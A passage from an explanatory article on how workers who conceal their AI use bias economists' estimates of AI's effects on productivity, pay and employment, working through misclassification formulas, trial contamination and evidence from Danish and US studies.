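share of the effect kept = (*s* − *f*) × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ (*r*(1 − *r*))

The share kept depends on how common AI use is, even if people's honesty doesn't change. With *s* at 80% and *f* at 2%, it varies like this:

| True share of users | Share of the effect kept |
|---|---|
| 5% | 67% |
| 20% | 86% |
| 50% | 81% |
| 80% | 54% |
| 90% | 35% |

When 90% of people use AI, about two thirds of those who say they don't use it actually do. If an economist repeated the same study every year, growth in AI use alone could lead them to conclude that AI was becoming less useful.

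Dennis Aigner's *Regression with a Binary Independent Variable Subject to Errors of Observation* (1973) works out how errors in a yes-or-no variable, such as whether someone uses AI, shrink an estimated effect. Arthur Lewbel's *Estimation of Average Treatment Effects with Misclassification* (2007) shows how to recover the true effect without knowing who was misclassified. Lewbel's method needs an additional variable that changes how many people use AI, but not AI's effect on them or how accurately they report using it, and such a variable is hard to find.

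### When hidden users differ from open users

The formula assumes that hidden users gain as much from AI as open users do, and that all groups would be equally productive, on average, without it. If hidden users gain more or less than open users, the estimate can be too high or too low. The table shows the second company again, with open users always gaining ten tasks.

| Gain per hidden user | Average gain across all users | Measured gap |
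|---|---|---|
| 0 tasks | 6 | 10.0 |
| 10 tasks | 10 | 5.2 |
| 20 tasks | 14 | 0.3 |
| 30 tasks | 18 | −4.5 |

In the first row, the comparison overstates the average gain by two thirds. In the last row, AI seems to make people less productive, although it helps everyone who uses it. The comparison overstates the average gain when hidden users gain less than about 4.5 tasks, a little under half as much as open users, and understates it when they gain more.

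Nobody appears to have measured which row is closest to the truth. People who save the most time have reasons to keep quiet about it, which suggests the lower rows, but many hidden users may use AI only occasionally, which suggests the top.

Hidden users can also differ in ability. Suppose the people who hide their AI use are those who struggle at work, and AI brings them from 90 tasks to the normal 100. Everyone who says "no" then completes 100 tasks, and the measured gap is ten, which is correct by accident. If the hidden users are the strongest staff, who go from 110 tasks to 120, the gap almost disappears. Economists can remove fixed differences in ability by following the same people from before they had AI, but this doesn't help if hidden users gain more from AI.

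### Secret use in the control group of a trial

A randomised trial doesn't rely on people admitting that they use AI. Researchers give AI to some people at random and compare everyone in that group with everyone in the control group. But people in the control group can often still use a chatbot on their phones.

Suppose AI cuts a task from 100 minutes to 80. Everyone in the treatment group uses it, and 30% of the control group secretly uses it too. The control group then averages 94 minutes, so the trial shows a saving of 14 minutes, or about 15%, when the true saving is 20 minutes, or 20%.

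Economists usually correct for this by dividing the difference in outcomes by the difference in use:

effect per user = difference in average outcome ÷ difference in the share who use AI

With the true rates, this gives 14 ÷ (1 − 0.30) = 20 minutes. If only half of the secret users admit it, the researchers will think 15% of the control group used AI and calculate 14 ÷ (1 − 0.15) = 16.5 minutes. The correction recovers less than half of the missing six minutes.

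False claims of use in the treatment group add to the error. People who received a free tool may feel they should have used it. If only 80% used it but everyone says they did, the researchers divide the trial's ten-minute saving by 85% instead of 50%. They get about 12 minutes, when the true figure is 20.

People in a control group have a reason to deny using AI, since using it may have broken the rules of the study. In Xu and Malkin's survey on Mechanical Turk, fewer than half of the people who appeared to have used AI admitted it. Researchers who ask a control group a similar question at the end of a trial may get similarly unreliable answers.

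Recording what people do is more reliable. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) describes a writing experiment by Noy and Zhang in which people with access to ChatGPT took about three minutes, on average, to paste in a large block of text and then spent another 14 minutes editing. The same kind of record from a control group would show who had pasted in a suspiciously complete draft, but not who had read an answer on a phone and typed it out.

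Secret AI use in control groups also makes trials from different years hard to compare. Suppose a tool saves 20 minutes. If 10% of the control group secretly uses AI in an early trial and 50% does in a later one, the tool will appear to save 18 minutes in the first trial and 10 in the second. A newer tool that saves more time could even appear to save less than an older one.

### Studies that use employers' encouragement

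Economists who cannot run a trial sometimes look for something that makes AI use more common at some workplaces than at others. One candidate is encouragement from the employer. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 and matched their answers to monthly payroll records. The workers were in 11 occupations where chatbots are likely to be useful, such as software development, teaching and accounting. Among workers whose employers encouraged chatbot use, 83% had used a chatbot for work, compared with 47% of other workers.

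*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), the latest version of the study, separates encouragement from other measures. It reports AI use of 41% where employers neither encouraged it nor provided a chatbot or training, 76% where they only encouraged it, and 93% where they did all three. Firms' age, size, productivity and ownership explain only 1.3% of the differences in encouragement within an occupation, which makes the comparison fairer than one between obviously different firms.

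The weakness is that encouragement can change whether people admit to using AI as well as whether they use it. An employee whose boss has just praised chatbots has less reason to hide using one. Suppose that without encouragement 60% of workers use AI but only 47% admit it, and that with encouragement 83% use it and all of them admit it. Encouragement then raises true use by 23 percentage points but reported use by 36. If AI adds ten tasks a month per user, the encouraged workplaces complete 2.3 more tasks a month per worker. Dividing 2.3 by the rise in reported use, 0.36, gives an estimate of 6.4 tasks per user, which is about a third too low.

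The error reverses if encouragement leaves honesty unchanged. If 90% of users admit using AI at both kinds of workplace, true use is about 52% without encouragement and 92% with it, a gap of 40 points. The encouraged workplaces then complete four more tasks per worker, and dividing by the 36-point gap in reported use gives 11.1 tasks, which is too high. Lewbel's method would work here, but not in the first case, where encouragement changes how accurately people report.

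The first case requires 78% of users at the other workplaces to admit using AI (47 ÷ 60), slightly below the range of 80% to 100% that seemed reasonable for an anonymous survey. Danish workers also seem to have been fairly open. The national statistics office sent the invitations, and employers did not see the answers. Humlum and Vestergaard found that where employers banned chatbots, reported use was still roughly a third of its baseline rate, so a good number of people admitted to breaking a rule, though others may have broken it without saying so.

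American data raise the same difficulty. Makridis found that employees who thought their organisation had a clear AI strategy were 27 points more likely to report using AI several times a week. A clear strategy may lead people to use AI more, or make them more comfortable reporting it. Frequent users may also be more likely to notice that a strategy exists.

Employers' encouragement can also distort the benefits that users report. If 400 open users save two hours a week each and 100 hidden users save four, the average in a survey is two hours. If encouragement leads the hidden users to disclose their use, the average rises 20%, to 2.4 hours, although nobody is saving more time. In the 2025 version of the Danish study, reported benefits were 10% to 40% greater where employers encouraged AI, so disclosure alone could produce a difference of that size.

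A check in the 2026 version suggests that people's outlook affects their answers. Among workers who said their employer encouraged AI, the share of users reporting time savings was ten percentage points higher. When Humlum and Vestergaard measured encouragement by colleagues' answers instead, the difference was about five points, though with a wide margin of error. Enthusiastic workers may be more likely both to feel encouraged and to believe they save time.

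### Could hidden users explain the Danish results?

Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbots had almost no effect on pay or working hours. Users earned about 9% more than comparable non-users where the employer encouraged AI and 4% more where it didn't, but the whole difference existed before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. After that, earnings grew at about the same rate in both groups. The 2025 version of the paper used payroll data up to June 2024 and ruled out average effects above 1%. The latest version uses data up to December 2024 and rules out average effects above 2%.

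Hidden users would make those limits too strict. If the comparison captured only 52% of the true effect, as at the second company, a limit of 1% would become about 2%, and the current limit of 2% would become about 4%. Chatbots could then have raised pay by somewhat more than the study's limits, but not by 10% or 15%.

Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish study compared users with people who said that they did not use AI and that their employer did not encourage it. At workplaces without encouragement, 47% of workers reported using AI. If nobody falsely claimed to use AI and hiding was unrelated to changes in pay, the table shows how many of the other 53% would be hidden users, depending on the share of users who report their use.

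| Users who admit it, where AI is not encouraged | True share of users there | Hidden users among those who say "no" | Limit on the effect, instead of 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 52% | 10% | 2.2% |
| 80% | 59% | 22% | 2.6% |
| 65% | 72% | 48% | 3.8% |
| 50% | 94% | 89% | 18% |

Hidden users could conceal a large effect on pay only if about half of all users denied using AI. In that case, 94% of workers at workplaces that did not encourage chatbot use would already have been using chatbots in late 2024, which is hard to believe.

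Several other findings depend less on what people say about their own AI use:

- Total hours at workplaces that encouraged AI did not change relative to others, and the estimates rule out effects above 2%. Workers have little reason to lie about their employer's policy. But encouragement raised reported use by only 36 points, so a limit of 2% for the whole workplace allows up to about 6% for each additional user, or 9% if true use rose by only 23 points.
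- The results for employment were similar when colleagues' answers, and not the worker's own, determined whether a workplace encouraged AI.
- The 11 occupations together kept a steady share of about 20% of all hours and earnings in Denmark. This comes entirely from payroll records, although gains in some jobs could have cancelled out losses in others.
- People who said they didn't use AI had similar pay growth whether or not their employer encouraged it. If AI had raised pay a lot, and more users hid it where there was no encouragement, then pay should have grown faster among the supposed non-users at those workplaces.

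The study also detected one effect. By December 2024, users had increased the time they worked in their latest occupation by about 4% of a full-time job relative to non-users, because more of them had changed occupation. Hidden users would have shrunk that difference too, but it was still large enough to detect.

About 99.5% of people who said they didn't use chatbots also said that chatbots had not affected their earnings. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the other answers were that they earned more, or less, "as a result of AI chatbots". A hidden user whose pay had risen would be unlikely to say so after denying any use.

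Hidden users are therefore unlikely to explain the near-zero effect on pay. A simpler explanation is that employers pass little of the benefit on to workers. The 2025 version estimated that only 3% to 7% of users' productivity gains reached their pay. Since users reported saving about 3% of their working hours, their pay would have risen by at most about 0.2%, which no survey of this size could detect. Hidden users would also lower the estimated share of gains that reaches pay, but even doubling that share would leave the rise far below the 2% limit. So unchanged pay is poor evidence about how much more productive AI makes people.

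Newer Danish research that starts from firms' own reports of AI use has found an effect on employment. Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, used the official survey of firms' technology to identify those that first used AI in 2023. They measured how each firm's employment departed from its earlier path, then compared adopters with non-adopters. By late 2025, adopters had fallen 11% further behind their earlier path than non-adopters had. The whole gap came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff, which hired fewer people but did not lay off more. Wages did not change.

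This doesn't necessarily contradict Humlum and Vestergaard, whose data end a year earlier and cover only chatbots. The two studies may also miss different kinds of AI use. A firm that tells the statistics office it has not adopted AI may still have many staff who use chatbots privately. But a manager who doesn't know that staff are saving time has no reason to hire fewer people because of it, so AI use the firm knows about may affect hiring more than concealed use does.

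### Comparing occupations instead of users

Some economists give each occupation an exposure score, which estimates how many of its tasks AI could help with, instead of asking workers whether they use AI. They then test whether highly exposed occupations have changed more than others since ChatGPT came out. Translators count as highly exposed and roofers do not, regardless of what they would report, so concealing AI use can't put a worker in the wrong group.

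A high exposure score doesn't mean that people use AI. Suppose that 60% of workers in exposed occupations use it and 20% in other occupations do. If AI raises a user's output by 10%, average output rises by 6% in the exposed occupations and 2% in the others, a difference of 4 percentage points. To work out the effect per user, an economist must divide that difference by the 40-point difference in use. The figure for use usually comes from a survey, so concealment still affects the estimate.

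Exposure scores often predict reported AI use poorly. Bick and colleagues compared several scores with US workers' answers and found that they explained between 5% and 53% of the differences in adoption across occupations. Four in five detailed occupations had adoption rates above 20%, but only one in six had a rate above 70%. Many people therefore say they don't use AI even though others in nearly the same job say they do, and an exposure score doesn't distinguish between the two groups.

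Clerical and administrative jobs had high exposure but relatively low reported use. Bick and colleagues suggest that these workers may have modest technology skills or face compliance and data privacy rules. Such rules may stop people from using AI, but they also give those who do use it a reason to deny it, so part of the mismatch could come from concealment rather than a flaw in the exposure scores.

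Exposed occupations may also change for reasons unrelated to AI, such as higher interest rates. In Denmark, as in the United States, employment of people aged 22 to 25 has fallen in several exposed occupations. In the Danish data, that age group's share of employment fell by about 0.6 points from about 8%. An exposure study could easily attribute this fall to AI, but Humlum and Vestergaard found that it was no larger at workplaces that encouraged chatbots, and calculated that encouragement could account for at most 0.14 points. Their test doesn't completely rule out AI as a cause, because 41% of workers had used a chatbot even where employers neither encouraged it nor provided a chatbot or training.

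*The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) combines an exposure study with a survey of 25,146 US workers, conducted in six waves between December 2024 and March 2026. The share using generative AI at work was about 30% by the end of March 2025 and in the mid-to-high 30s later that year. The later figure is a little below the 41% that Bick and colleagues found at the end of 2025. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues first asked workers whether they had heard of generative AI. When Bick and colleagues tested this question order, it lowered reported use, so it may explain some of the difference.

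On average, workers estimated a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years. The average was 25% among those who used it at work and 18% among those who didn't. Within broad occupations and demographic groups, each extra ten hours of use a week was associated with a 3.2-percentage-point increase in perceived risk. For comparison, a 2024 New York Fed survey found that workers expected a 13% chance of losing their job for any reason over the next year.

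The feared job losses had not happened. Hartley and colleagues used exposure scores to examine job advertisements and how often people left work. Advertisements had fallen slightly in exposed occupations and moves into unemployment had risen slightly, but both changes were small enough to be due to chance. They consider their estimates precise enough to rule out job losses as large as people have predicted.

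Concealment can bias this study's seven-point difference in fear between users and non-users, but not its results on job losses, which don't use the survey answers. If 37% of workers report using AI and 80% of users admit it, about 15% of the supposed non-users are hidden users. If they are as worried as open users, the true difference is about eight points. If they hid their use because they fear being replaced, they may be more worried than open users, in which case the difference would be larger still.

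### Time savings that workers keep to themselves

Firms' output data don't depend on anyone admitting to AI use, so they capture the extra work of hidden users. But they leave out any time that a worker saves with AI and doesn't spend on work.

Suppose that 40 of a firm's 100 employees use AI and that each saves four hours in a 40-hour week. Together they save 160 of the firm's 4,000 weekly hours, or 4%. How much of this the firm can see depends on what they do next:

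| What users do with the saved time | Rise in the firm's output | Change in paid hours |
|---|---|---|
| Spend all of it on more work | About 4% | None |
| Spend half of it on more work | About 2% | None |
| Keep all of it | None | None |

In the last row, a survey could correctly find that users save a tenth of their week while the firm's accounts correctly show no productivity gain. Payroll records would also miss the free time, because the employees are still paid for 40 hours. The lack of any effect on recorded hours in Denmark is therefore consistent with people finishing their work early and staying at their desks.

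Few Danish workers say they would keep the time AI saves them for themselves. Humlum and Vestergaard asked workers what they expected to do if a chatbot saved them time, and let them choose several answers. Among users who reported saving time, 85% chose other tasks, 29% more of the same tasks, 7% more breaks and 6% more leisure. The true share who keep some of their time could be considerably higher, because few employees like to say that they would take a longer break. The survey also cannot show how many hours they keep.

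A comparison between firms can also understate the benefit of adopting AI when workers spend all the saved time on work. If staff at a firm counted as a non-adopter secretly use chatbots to produce more, its output rises along with the adopters' output, and the measured difference shrinks. An economist who looked only at that firm's accounts might attribute the improvement to better management.

Estimates of hours saved depend especially on a small group of people. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Time at Work*, surveyed 38,375 US adults in summer 2026 and found that 45% of workers used AI for work at least monthly. Only 9% of workers said it saved them eight or more hours a week, but they accounted for more than half of the hours saved. If a fifth of these workers had denied using AI, the measured adoption rate would have been only about two percentage points lower, while the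 estimate of total hours saved would have fallen by more than a tenth.

Even when people answer honestly, the way researchers record their answers can hide those who save the most time. The highest option in the Danish survey was "more than an hour per day", which Humlum and Vestergaard counted as 90 minutes. That is 7.5 hours over a five-day week, so nobody in their estimate could save enough time to be in the top group of American workers. Researchers who want to measure total time saved should let people enter a number of hours, and should check separately whether those who save the most are willing to say so.
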